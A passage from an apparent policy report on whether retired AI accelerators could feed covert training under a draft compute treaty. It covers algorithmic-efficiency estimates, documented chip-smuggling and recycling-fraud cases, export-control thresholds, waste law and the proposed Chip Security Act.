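These estimates measure how much compute someone needs to reproduce an ability that already exists, which is the right measure for a covert program with old hardware. A year of training on 10,000 A100s provides 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The next table shows how many years of progress in methods it would take before a run of that size could match a larger run using 2026 methods.

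| Yearly fall in compute needed | To match 10^26 FLOP | To match 5 × 10^26 FLOP | To match 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 years | 3.9 years | 5.2 years |
| 3-fold | 1.0 year | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 0.5 years | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 20-fold | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |

Even at the slowest rate, a stock that looks useless compared with the largest training runs of 2026 could reproduce their results in the early 2030s, if the chips still worked and research continued unchecked.

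Recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the 13 published models. It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

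A model's predictions can improve because its developer used more compute or used it better, and only the second would help someone with a fixed stock of old chips. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, argues that both happened at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model released around March 2026 then combined two years of accumulated research with a catch-up in scale. If so, part of the jump is a one-off. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period and tested on a small amount of text. The METR analysis is good evidence that pretraining has recently improved faster, but it doesn't justify multiplying the yearly rates in the table by seven.

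*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the startup Magic, provides more direct evidence. It reports matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, or around half of what GPT-3 took. That much training would take less than two days on 10,000 A100s, or about two months on 290. The saving ranged from 45-fold when measured on research papers to 127-fold on mathematics. Magic trained on recent Blackwell systems, and a recipe for very large models might lose some of its advantage on chips with less memory and slower links. Even a fivefold saving, about a tenth of what Magic reports, would matter under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

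### Whether limits on research would help

If the draft treaty's restrictions on research worked, the yearly rates in the table would fall toward zero. A program could still use whatever its researchers knew on the day the agreement began, including methods that companies had kept secret.

A compute limit might also slow research on its own, because some improvements work only at large scale. Epoch AI cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times. On this account, much of the past decade's progress came from scaling up a few good ideas, and researchers limited to small runs would gain less from new ones.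 The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, though, so the 20,000-fold figure extends the trend by five orders of magnitude.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects that the effect is small in practice. AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their runs barely changes in that time, so growing scale can't explain much of the gains they see. This is a guess about private data, and Davidson asks companies to publish the figures that would test it.

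Scale matters less for old chips than this dispute might suggest. A covert program limited to 10^24 FLOP would still be above the range where the transformer's advantage became enormous, so it would keep the benefit of the major algorithmic advances already found. It might lose some later advances that help only at 10^26 FLOP.

Better data can also reduce the compute needed for training, and Epoch AI thinks it may account for most of the recent gains in efficiency. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the stronger model's ability with 3 percent of the original training compute. A developer with a copy of a strong model could generate such data in secret, and restrictions on publishing research would do little to stop it.

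### Reinforcement learning and running models

A covert program could download an existing model and train it further instead of starting from scratch. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on such further training. Ten thousand A100s would exceed that limit in about a day, and 290 would exceed it in five weeks.

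Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan notes that measures of pretraining leave this stage out entirely, and the omission is large. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared downloadable reasoning models with equally good pretraining and found that their ability still rose about half as fast (35 to 75 percent) as that of the best downloadable models.

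Old chips suit reinforcement learning better than pretraining. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating the model's attempts at tasks, and separate groups of chips can do this independently, exchanging results and loading a new version of the model only occasionally. A mix of A100s and V100s on a mediocre network could generate attempts while a smaller, well-connected cluster updated the model.

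When generating text, a chip often spends more time reading the model's parameters from memory than doing arithmetic. An 80 GB A100 can read about 2 terabytes a second and an H100 about 3.35, so an A100 counts as about 0.6 of an H100 by memory speed, compared with 0.32 by arithmetic speed. A V100 counts as about 0.27 instead of 0.13. Old chips can therefore be up to twice as useful for generating text as their count in H100-equivalents implies, if the model fits in their memory. At 4 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120B takes up about 60 GB, which fits on one 80 GB A100 but needs at least four 16 GB V100s.

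The newest systems have also pulled ahead at running AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI, which now rates hardware for this work on all three, finds that the world's capacity to run agents has grown nearly twice as much in a year as its arithmetic capacity. Racks of 72 linked Blackwells handle very large models especially well. Old chips are therefore further behind commercially, but they are no less useful to a program that only runs and improves a model of moderate size.

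These uses are also why the draft should limit memory as well as computing speed. The 17 A100s that exceed the memory limit match about ten H100s at generating text, although the limit seems needlessly strict for pretraining.

### Gaming cards as an alternative

A government that found used accelerators hard to obtain could stockpile gaming cards, which shops sell new worldwide. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, modeled such an effort by China. It found that a well-funded buyer could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better enforcement could cut the number to about a third.

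High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and have three to six times the rated arithmetic performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that data-center chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. If the data-center chip in that comparison is roughly an H100, a gaming card trains large models about as fast as an A100. A used 40 GB A100 can cost about the same as a new high-end gaming card, so a buyer has little reason to prefer either on price alone.

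The A100 is easier to use than gaming cards because it has more memory and usually comes in a server that links eight chips. Gaming cards lack those links, don't fit neatly into server racks and come with a driver license that forbids use in data centers. IAPS considers these problems manageable with enough engineering, and the Shenzhen workshops that rebuild gaming cards for servers have solved some of them.

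Gaming cards are easier to collect in secret than data-center accelerators because millions of people own them legitimately. A registry that tracked every A100 through resale would still miss a warehouse full of gaming cards bought in small lots. IAPS expected the stockpile to be large enough to quickly reproduce GPT-4, whose training took about 20 times the FLOP that the draft treaty allows. An agreement with a ceiling that low would also need some way to find large collections of gaming cards. Otherwise, the difficulty of buying old accelerators would delay a determined cheat only slightly.

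For China, used accelerators and gaming cards may matter less than domestic production. IAPS estimated that the stockpile would amount to at most a fifth of the computing capacity of the AI chips China was likely to make. A government with its own chip factories could divert new chips before anyone registered them, while one without factories would depend much more on what it could buy. For such a buyer, used accelerators and gaming cards are substitutes.

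## Criminal cases, tracking experiments and audits: where custody records failed

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a used accelerator from its first owner to a hidden cluster. The closest evidence concerns smugglers who moved accelerators away from the address in the paperwork, and recyclers who sold or exported goods they had promised to process domestically.

### How many chips left the records

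Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought restricted chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 despite the American export ban, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

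One of Epoch AI's two methods starts with the cases that prosecutors and journalists described in 2024 and 2025, in which about 282,000 H100-equivalents allegedly went missing or left for China. Epoch AI lowers that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on its last step, the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the servers in the largest case, and between none and all of the missing chips in the second largest. Using the midpoints reduces the total from 282,000 to about 190,000. Taking 80 percent of that, to allow for inaccurate reports, leaves about 150,000. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 600,000. It is 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent, and 190,000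 if they detect 80 percent. Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone could produce a range about that wide.

Epoch AI took the detection rate mainly from studies of tax evasion, where about 25 percent of cases come to light, and corporate fraud, where about 33 percent do, rather than from data on chips. It argues that investigators should do better with chips than with drugs, because catching one exporter exposes that exporter's earlier shipments. Epoch AI gives the upper end of the rate as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note.

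The other method starts from the market inside China, where dealers openly advertise restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges, would sell 120,000. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and estimates a total of 700,000 H100-equivalents over the whole period, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

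The results of the two methods overlap, but ranges this wide were almost certain to. The dealer method also follows an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, so it is not an independent look at the market. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers may have advertised the same chips.

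Customs records provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap this large is what one would expect if exporters hid the destination from Malaysian officials and importers had no reason to hide the goods from Chinese officials, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. A registry could use the same comparison, because a false entry is harder to sustain when another government has its own record of the shipment.

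No government kept a chip registry in these years, so the estimate measures how many chips got past export licensing, customer checks and occasional inspections. Fewer chips would probably go missing under a registry that tracked each one, but some of the deceptions in these cases would still work.

### Servers declared in one place and sent to another

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the indictment, summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely declared itself their final user. The indictment also alleges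 that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

The indictment also alleges that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real servers, including in a warehouse that the manufacturer audited in August 2025. They allegedly later prepared some of the same replicas, with serial-number labels, for an inspection by the US Commerce Department, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun working on them.

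Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). AsiaOne also reports that the replicas were staged for that inspection in December 2025. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, which has cut ties with all three men.

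An inspector who counted boxes and checked labels against a list could have found nothing wrong. Switching on a sample of the servers would have exposed the fraud immediately, because a replica has no processor and so no fused number to read. But few warehouses have the power and cooling to run an eight-chip server, and an owner can plausibly say that the machines are waiting for a data center to be ready. Retired chips also sit in warehouses awaiting resale, so a registry would have this problem most often with secondhand stock.

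Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Bloomberg calculated from the two countries' customs data that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, according to the Thai newspaper Thairath. Nvidia had visited the company's sites and cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

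Some or all of the 50,000 may have an innocent explanation. Chips can spend months in transit or storage before anyone installs them, and customs forms describe servers and racks, so Bloomberg had to work out how many GPUs were inside. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denied breaking the rules, according to an account carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Epoch AI treats any number from zero to 50,000 as possible. Investigators would need a list of individual chips to identify the missing ones and search for them, because the 50,000 figure is only the difference between two totals.

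The dispute widened in November 2026, when the Commerce and Justice Departments issued a joint statement, which TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement* summarizes. Commerce had opened its inquiry in 2024, and its agents later searched Megaspeed's premises with help from Singapore's police. The Justice Department has since taken over the inquiry as a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs officials whether the company's local subsidiary re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). At least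 two years after the first inquiry, the company and several governments were still trying to establish where the chips were, which suggests that a census is slow when it starts from purchase records.

Even Megaspeed's ownership is in doubt. Nvidia said the company had no Chinese shareholders, but C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced it to a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. A registry could record the company's name correctly and still not show who controlled the chips.

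### What sellers' checks can do

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that the imports continued after the date when Nvidia says it cut the company off. The equipment may already have been on its way, or it may have come from another supplier, since press reports name the server maker Aivres as one of Megaspeed's sources. A chip designer has much less control over stock it has already sold to others than over its own choice of customers.

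Screening does stop some buyers. About two weeks after the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors charged three other people with conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that those would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia has an interest in saying so. Failed purchases leave no diverted chips behind, and Epoch AI leaves known failures out of its database, so the published cases make screening look less effective than it is.

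A manufacturer's records are most useful for the first delivery, where they can give investigators a customer to question. In late 2026, for example, a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, and its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the server to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026).

Paper records also failed in the case that led to the first American conviction for smuggling AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran HAO Global near Houston, pleaded guilty in a case involving shell companies, false shipping documents and more than $160 million of chips, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from this case, the number the plea agreement indicates reached China.

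### Few of the smuggled chips were old

Epoch AI's list of cases has no column for whether chips were new or used. Court papers and press accounts make this clear for the two largest cases, but not for most of the others.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Models | New or used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | Half B200 | New |
| Megaspeed (missing chips) | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Mostly B200 | New |
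| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | H100 | Unclear |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 | H100 | Unclear |
| HAO Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | H100 | Unclear |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | A100 | Unclear |
| A Shenzhen merchant | 60 | 19 | A100 | Unclear |
| A college student | 6 | 2 | A100 | Unclear |

None of the listed cases clearly involves a retired accelerator. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which both concern new equipment, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. The only chips that Epoch AI identifies as older than the Hopper generation are 466 A100s, or 0.3 percent of about 157,000 chips.

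The closest criminal case involves Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never dealt in real estate. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with using it to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology to China* (2025). Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 allegedly carried 400 A100s. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

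It is unclear whether these A100s were used. The model was over four years old by then, but their supplier was an Alabama distributor that sold AI hardware from several brands and had acquired the chips legally, according to Tom's Hardware, so they could have been unsold stock. The price doesn't settle the question either, because the defendants received about $3.89 million from China for the whole scheme, or at most about $9,700 per A100, and both new and used ones sold for less than that.

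By Epoch AI's measure, this case accounted for less than 0.05 percent of the alleged total. Yet at 35 percent utilization, 400 A100s would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about nine months. Export enforcement reasonably concentrates on the largest shipments, but an agreement with a low ceiling would also have to catch small ones.

The small number of used chips in these cases is weak evidence that few used chips are diverted. Smugglers could charge much more for a B200 than for an A100, and prosecutors had the most to gain from pursuing cases that involved the most money. Supermicro's compliance staff and Nvidia's site visits produced part of the evidence in the biggest cases, but no manufacturer audits the buyers of secondhand machines. Selling a used A100 within China breaks no Chinese law, and the sale would not appear in an American indictment.

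The assumptions behind the national estimates also suggest that investigators miss most smuggled older chips. Epoch AI assumed that about 17 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, and CNAS assumed about 33 percent. Those shares of each group's total for that year come to roughly 29,000 and 45,000 A100s, many of which may have been secondhand. The cases that name A100s account for only one or two percent of those totals, while Epoch AI assumes a 25 percent detection rate for smuggling as a whole. Some cases do not name the model, so the real share is probably somewhat higher.

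Searches do turn up small lots of restricted chips. C4ADS searched Chinese government purchasing records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought for a total of $1.7 million, bundled into much larger contracts. The chips cost about $30,000 each, roughly the price of a new H100, so this search too may have found mostly new hardware. C4ADS also used trade data to find 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

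### Trackers in discarded electronics

When an owner sends a chip for recycling, the record normally ends with a certificate. The best test of recyclers' promises comes from the Basel Action Network (BAN), a Seattle environmental group that campaigns against toxic waste exports. In 2014 it began hiding GPS trackers in old electronics and handing in the devices like any other customer.

For its first American study, BAN put trackers in 200 printers and monitors that were broken beyond economical repair. It delivered 149 to recycling companies and most of the rest to Goodwill charity shops. Based on the tracking data, 65 of the 200, or 32.5 percent, appeared to have left the country, according to the trade publication Resource Recycling. Most of these went to Asia, according to *Tracking E-Waste Across the World* by MIT Senseable City Lab, which worked on the project with BAN.

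BAN repeated the experiment in ten European countries in 2017 with 314 monitors, desktop computers and printers. Only 19 (6 percent) were exported, according to European Recycling Platform's *Illegale e-waste exports, the map from Basel Action Network* (2019). About 11 reached developing countries. One German monitor ended up at a junkyard in Thailand, which BAN put on the cover of *Holes in the Circular Economy* (2019).

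Chance alone cannot explain a fivefold difference between samples of this size. Stricter European rules may explain part of it, and so may BAN's non-random choice of devices and drop-off points. One country's export share is therefore a poor guide to another's, even for the same sort of equipment.

A tracker shows where a device went, but not whether the recycler knew it would go there. The first buyer may have sold it to a broker who exported it. The recycler's knowledge matters little for a chip registry, because the chip would be missing either way, but it matters for deciding whom to regulate. BAN wants exports banned, which gives it a reason to publicize bad results, although a GPS track that ends in Hong Kong is hard to exaggerate.

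BAN's most recent investigation dealt with equipment closer to accelerators. Fortune (2025) reports that it took two years and found at least ten American companies exporting used electronics, including corporate IT equipment, to Asia and the Middle East. BAN counted companies instead of tracking a sample of devices, so the investigation gives no loss rate to compare with the earlier ones.

### Promises and certificates

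BAN's trackers exposed one of the largest frauds in American recycling, at Total Reclaim in Seattle. The company was the biggest participant in Washington state's recycling program and had publicly pledged not to export hazardous waste. Between 2008 and 2015, its two owners had at least 8.3 million pounds of flat-screen monitors shipped to Hong Kong, where laborers smashed them apart without protection from the mercury inside. According to the charging document quoted in Resource Recycling (2018), the company sold the monitors to a third party for export.

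The owners hid this from customers and auditors with false documents and an undisclosed storage site, and when BAN confronted them, they altered hundreds of shipping records. In 2019 a judge sentenced each to 28 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Owners of Northwest's Largest Electronics Recycling Firm Sentenced to Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy*). The practice had continued for about six years before a tracker revealed it. An auditor who relied on the company's paperwork had little chance of detecting the exports, because the people who exported the monitors also wrote the records.

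Proper disposal would have cost Total Reclaim about $2.6 million, or 31 cents a pound. A single A100 is worth thousands of dollars, so a dishonest recycler would gain far more by saving one from destruction than by exporting a pallet of monitors.

Valuable devices sent for destruction can be stolen instead, as a dispute between Apple and GEEP, a Canadian recycling company, suggests. Apple sent GEEP more than 500,000 iPhones, iPads and watches for destruction between 2015 and 2017. In a lawsuit filed in 2020, Apple said that 18 percent of them were still connecting to mobile networks, and demanded about 31 million Canadian dollars. The true share could be higher, because devices without a mobile connection would not have been counted. GEEP denied wrongdoing and said three employees had stolen the devices for themselves. Apple replied that the three were senior managers. No court appears to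 have ruled on who was responsible, but both sides accepted that devices had left the plant intact.

Apple could catch the problem because a working phone connects to a network using its own identifier. An accelerator in a covert cluster would not need to contact Nvidia or anyone else. A registry would therefore have to confirm a chip's destruction when it happened, because it could not count on detecting later that the chip was still in use.

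Companies have also lost track of equipment while clearing out server halls. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm $35 million for how it had disposed of old equipment over several years. The bank had hired a moving company to decommission thousands of hard drives and servers, although the company had no experience of destroying data. The movers sold thousands of devices to another firm, and some later appeared on an online auction site with customers' data still on them. The bank recovered only a small part of the equipment. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The machines could disappear without anyone forging a serial number because the bank was not watching its contractor closely enough to notice.

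### Military surplus

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, tested how well the military kept records of sensitive equipment by sending investigators to buy military surplus under false identities.

The GAO reported in 2006 that its investigators had posed as private citizens and bought body-armor plates, fighter-aircraft parts and test equipment for missile radar from the Pentagon's sales contractor. Posing as employees of a defense contractor, they also left Pentagon disposal warehouses with goods that had originally cost about $1.1 million, including mounts for shoulder-fired missiles. The Pentagon's records were adequate in principle, because they already classified equipment by whether staff had to destroy it before disposal, but staff released some items that they should have destroyed.

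The GAO found a similar weakness in 2017 in a program that gives surplus equipment to police forces. It applied as a fictitious law enforcement agency and received more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles. Every database in a chip registry could likewise record a transfer correctly even though the new owner did not exist.

Undercover tests like these prove that a control can fail, but not how often it does. The investigators chose where to probe and did not report how many ordinary requests staff handled correctly. The 2006 report gives some idea of scale, since the GAO also traced 2,669 sensitive items that the sales contractor had sold to 79 buyers in about eight months. Even a small number of such sales can be harmful, though this number is small relative to the enormous quantity of goods the department disposes of.

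### How far phones and monitors predict chips

Broken monitors end up abroad because proper disposal costs money. A working accelerator is an asset, so its owner would normally sell it and would send it for destruction only under a legal order or to protect confidential hardware. BAN left laptops, tablets and phones out of its American study because they are more sought after for reuse, so its 32.5 percent figure measures how recyclers treat equipment with little reuse value.

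High value gives employees and recyclers a reason to steal equipment, but it also gives owners a reason to pay for guards, cameras and witnesses. Apple's devices were worth protecting, yet by Apple's account nearly a fifth still went missing. Of the equipment in these cases, those devices are probably the most similar to retired chips, but the evidence comes from one contractor in one lawsuit.

A large cloud company that shredded its own chips on site would very likely prevent diversion better than GEEP did, because no outside firm would handle the chips intact. On-site shredding offers no assurance, however, if the company's government wants the chips diverted. Every recycling case here involves people cheating their customers for profit, whereas a state running a covert program could order the owner, the recycler and the auditor to keep the same false records.

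The following figures apply the recorded loss rates to an order to destroy 5,000 A100s. They assume 35 percent utilization and illustrate scale rather than forecast losses.

| Source of the loss rate | Share lost | A100s lost out of 5,000 | Time for them to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN's European study | 6% | 300 | About a year |
| Apple's claim against GEEP | 18% | 900 | About 4 months |
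| BAN's first American study | 32.5% | 1,625 | About 2 months |

Even at the lowest rate, a single buyer who collected all the lost chips would have enough for a forbidden training run within a year. The tolerable loss rate also falls as the number of chips rises. If an agreement required destroying 100,000 A100s, losses would have to stay below 0.3 percent to keep a cheat from gathering the about 290 chips that such a run requires. BAN's experiments were too small to detect a rate that low, since even if 200 trackers showed no losses, the true rate could still be about 1.5 percent.

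## What export law, waste law and draft treaties require when a chip is sold or scrapped

The smugglers and recyclers in those cases broke laws or contracts, but most secondhand sales are legal and leave no public record of where the chip went. An American company that sells an A100 to another American company does not have to report the sale to any government agency. The laws that do apply to old accelerators have aims other than tracking them, such as keeping fast chips out of certain countries, limiting trade in toxic waste and protecting data.

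### Export rules go by speed and ignore age

American export rules rate an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits in each number

Datasheets already count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so a chip's TPP is its listed speed without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits. With 16-bit numbers, a V100's speed of 125 gives a TPP of 2,000, and an A100's speed of 312 gives 4,992. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps ratings consistent across formats. For example, the A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit whole numbers, but its TPP is the same.

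The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. This makes it harder to avoid the limits by selling several small chips instead of one large one. Since November 2023, the main category of controlled AI chips has covered any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers somewhat weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

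| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Controlled as an AI chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 340 | 610 | 0.6 | No |
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |

The A100 exceeds the main limit by only 4 percent, and the V100 falls below every limit. A dealer can therefore export V100s to most of the world without a license, although embargoes and bans on particular buyers still apply. Another rule requires a license for chips below the limits if the exporter knows they will go into a Chinese supercomputer with more than 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic. Reaching that level would take about 12,800 V100s. A cluster of 10,000 would stay below it but could still, within a month, exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

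Used chips remain subject to export controls because the control categories depend on technical characteristics. A six-year-old A100 that has had three owners has the same total processing performance (TPP) as a new one. American jurisdiction still applies once the chip is abroad, so a Malaysian owner who wants to send an A100 to China needs an American license. Even exporters who ship parts as scrap must describe them in enough detail to identify their category.

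The rules for China loosened somewhat in January 2026. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for H200s and a comparable AMD chip, and began to review applications case by case. Exporters must attest, among other things, that their Chinese customers check who uses the chips. Total shipments may not exceed half of each chip's American sales, which would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. If China receives close to that many, a Hopper chip in a Chinese repair shop will no longer be strong evidence of smuggling, and a large lawful stock will reach retirement age there in the 2030s. The cap would allow few A100 exports, since the model is discontinued and half its American sales is close to zero.

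An exporter normally declares a shipment's category, value, quantity and recipient and keeps the records for five years, but does not have to declare each chip's serial number. American customs rules require the identification number of every exported used car, even though a used car is often worth less than an H100. Export filings can therefore show that 500 controlled chips went to a company in Singapore, but they can't identify the individual chips. The dispute over Megaspeed's missing chips shows how hard it is to investigate a difference between two totals.

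Sellers file nothing when they sell chips inside the United States. They can be prosecuted if they know that a buyer plans to export the chips illegally, which encourages some of them to ask questions but does not create a record that an inspector could consult. Most retired chips will first be resold in the United States, the market where the law requires the fewest records.

### Waste law and working chips

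The Basel Convention governs the movement of hazardous waste between countries. Amendments that took effect on January 1, 2025 extended its controls to all electronic waste, whether hazardous or not. The exporting country must now notify the importing country and any country the waste crosses, and wait for written consent. The forms identify the waste by type and give its weight or volume, so a ton of A100 boards could look much the same on paper as a ton of circuit boards from broken printers.

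The United States signed the convention in 1990 but never ratified it. Member countries generally may not trade covered waste with the United States without a separate agreement. An American recycler can therefore ship a container without breaking American waste law even if importing it is illegal at its destination. BAN's two tracking studies predate the amendments, so fewer discarded monitors may be leaving the United States and Europe now.

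The amendments have much less effect on accelerators, because working equipment sold for direct reuse is not waste under the convention. An exporter needs consent to send a shredded A100 across a border, but not to send a tested one to a new owner. Countries disagree about whether broken equipment sent abroad for repair counts as waste, so exporters may be able to ship faulty chips to a repair workshop without consent.

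European law requires more evidence. A company that ships used electronics out of the European Union as working goods must be able to show that it tested each item, and the test record must accompany the shipment. The record could include a chip's serial number, but the only identification number the rules require is a type number, which is the same for every A100 of a given version.

### What a certificate certifies

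Companies often ask an ITAD firm for proof that it has erased their data. The usual reference is Special Publication 800-88 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes three levels: clearing data with ordinary commands, purging it so that a laboratory could not recover it, and destroying the device. NIST's sample certificate includes the storage device's serial number, the method used and the person responsible.

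An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so there is little to erase. An ITAD firm could follow the guide and certify every drive in a server by serial number without listing the server's eight GPUs, and the certificate would still be accurate if the firm then sold them.

Recyclers certified under R2, a widely used standard for electronics recycling, must have sound procedures for sorting, testing, data security and choosing the companies that receive their materials. They must track hazardous components to the final processor, but they can sell equipment that passes their tests to any lawful buyer. The recycling certificate a customer receives typically gives a date and a weight.

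Certification also depends on honest records. Total Reclaim was certified under e-Stewards, a rival standard sponsored by the Basel Action Network (BAN), while its owners were secretly exporting monitors. Adding chip identifiers to certificates would cost little and would let investigators search for a particular chip if it reappeared, but someone independent would still need to watch the destruction.

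### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the proposal closest to becoming American law, would make the Commerce Department require some way of checking whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden country. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March, and by July it was expected to be part of the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for adding a group of chip bills to the final defense bill.

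The text has become more flexible over time. An earlier version, published by the House Select Committee on China, would have required location checks on every covered chip within 180 days. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June gives Commerce a year and a choice of methods:

- audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls the chips, including their repair and disposal
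- location checks over a network
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing

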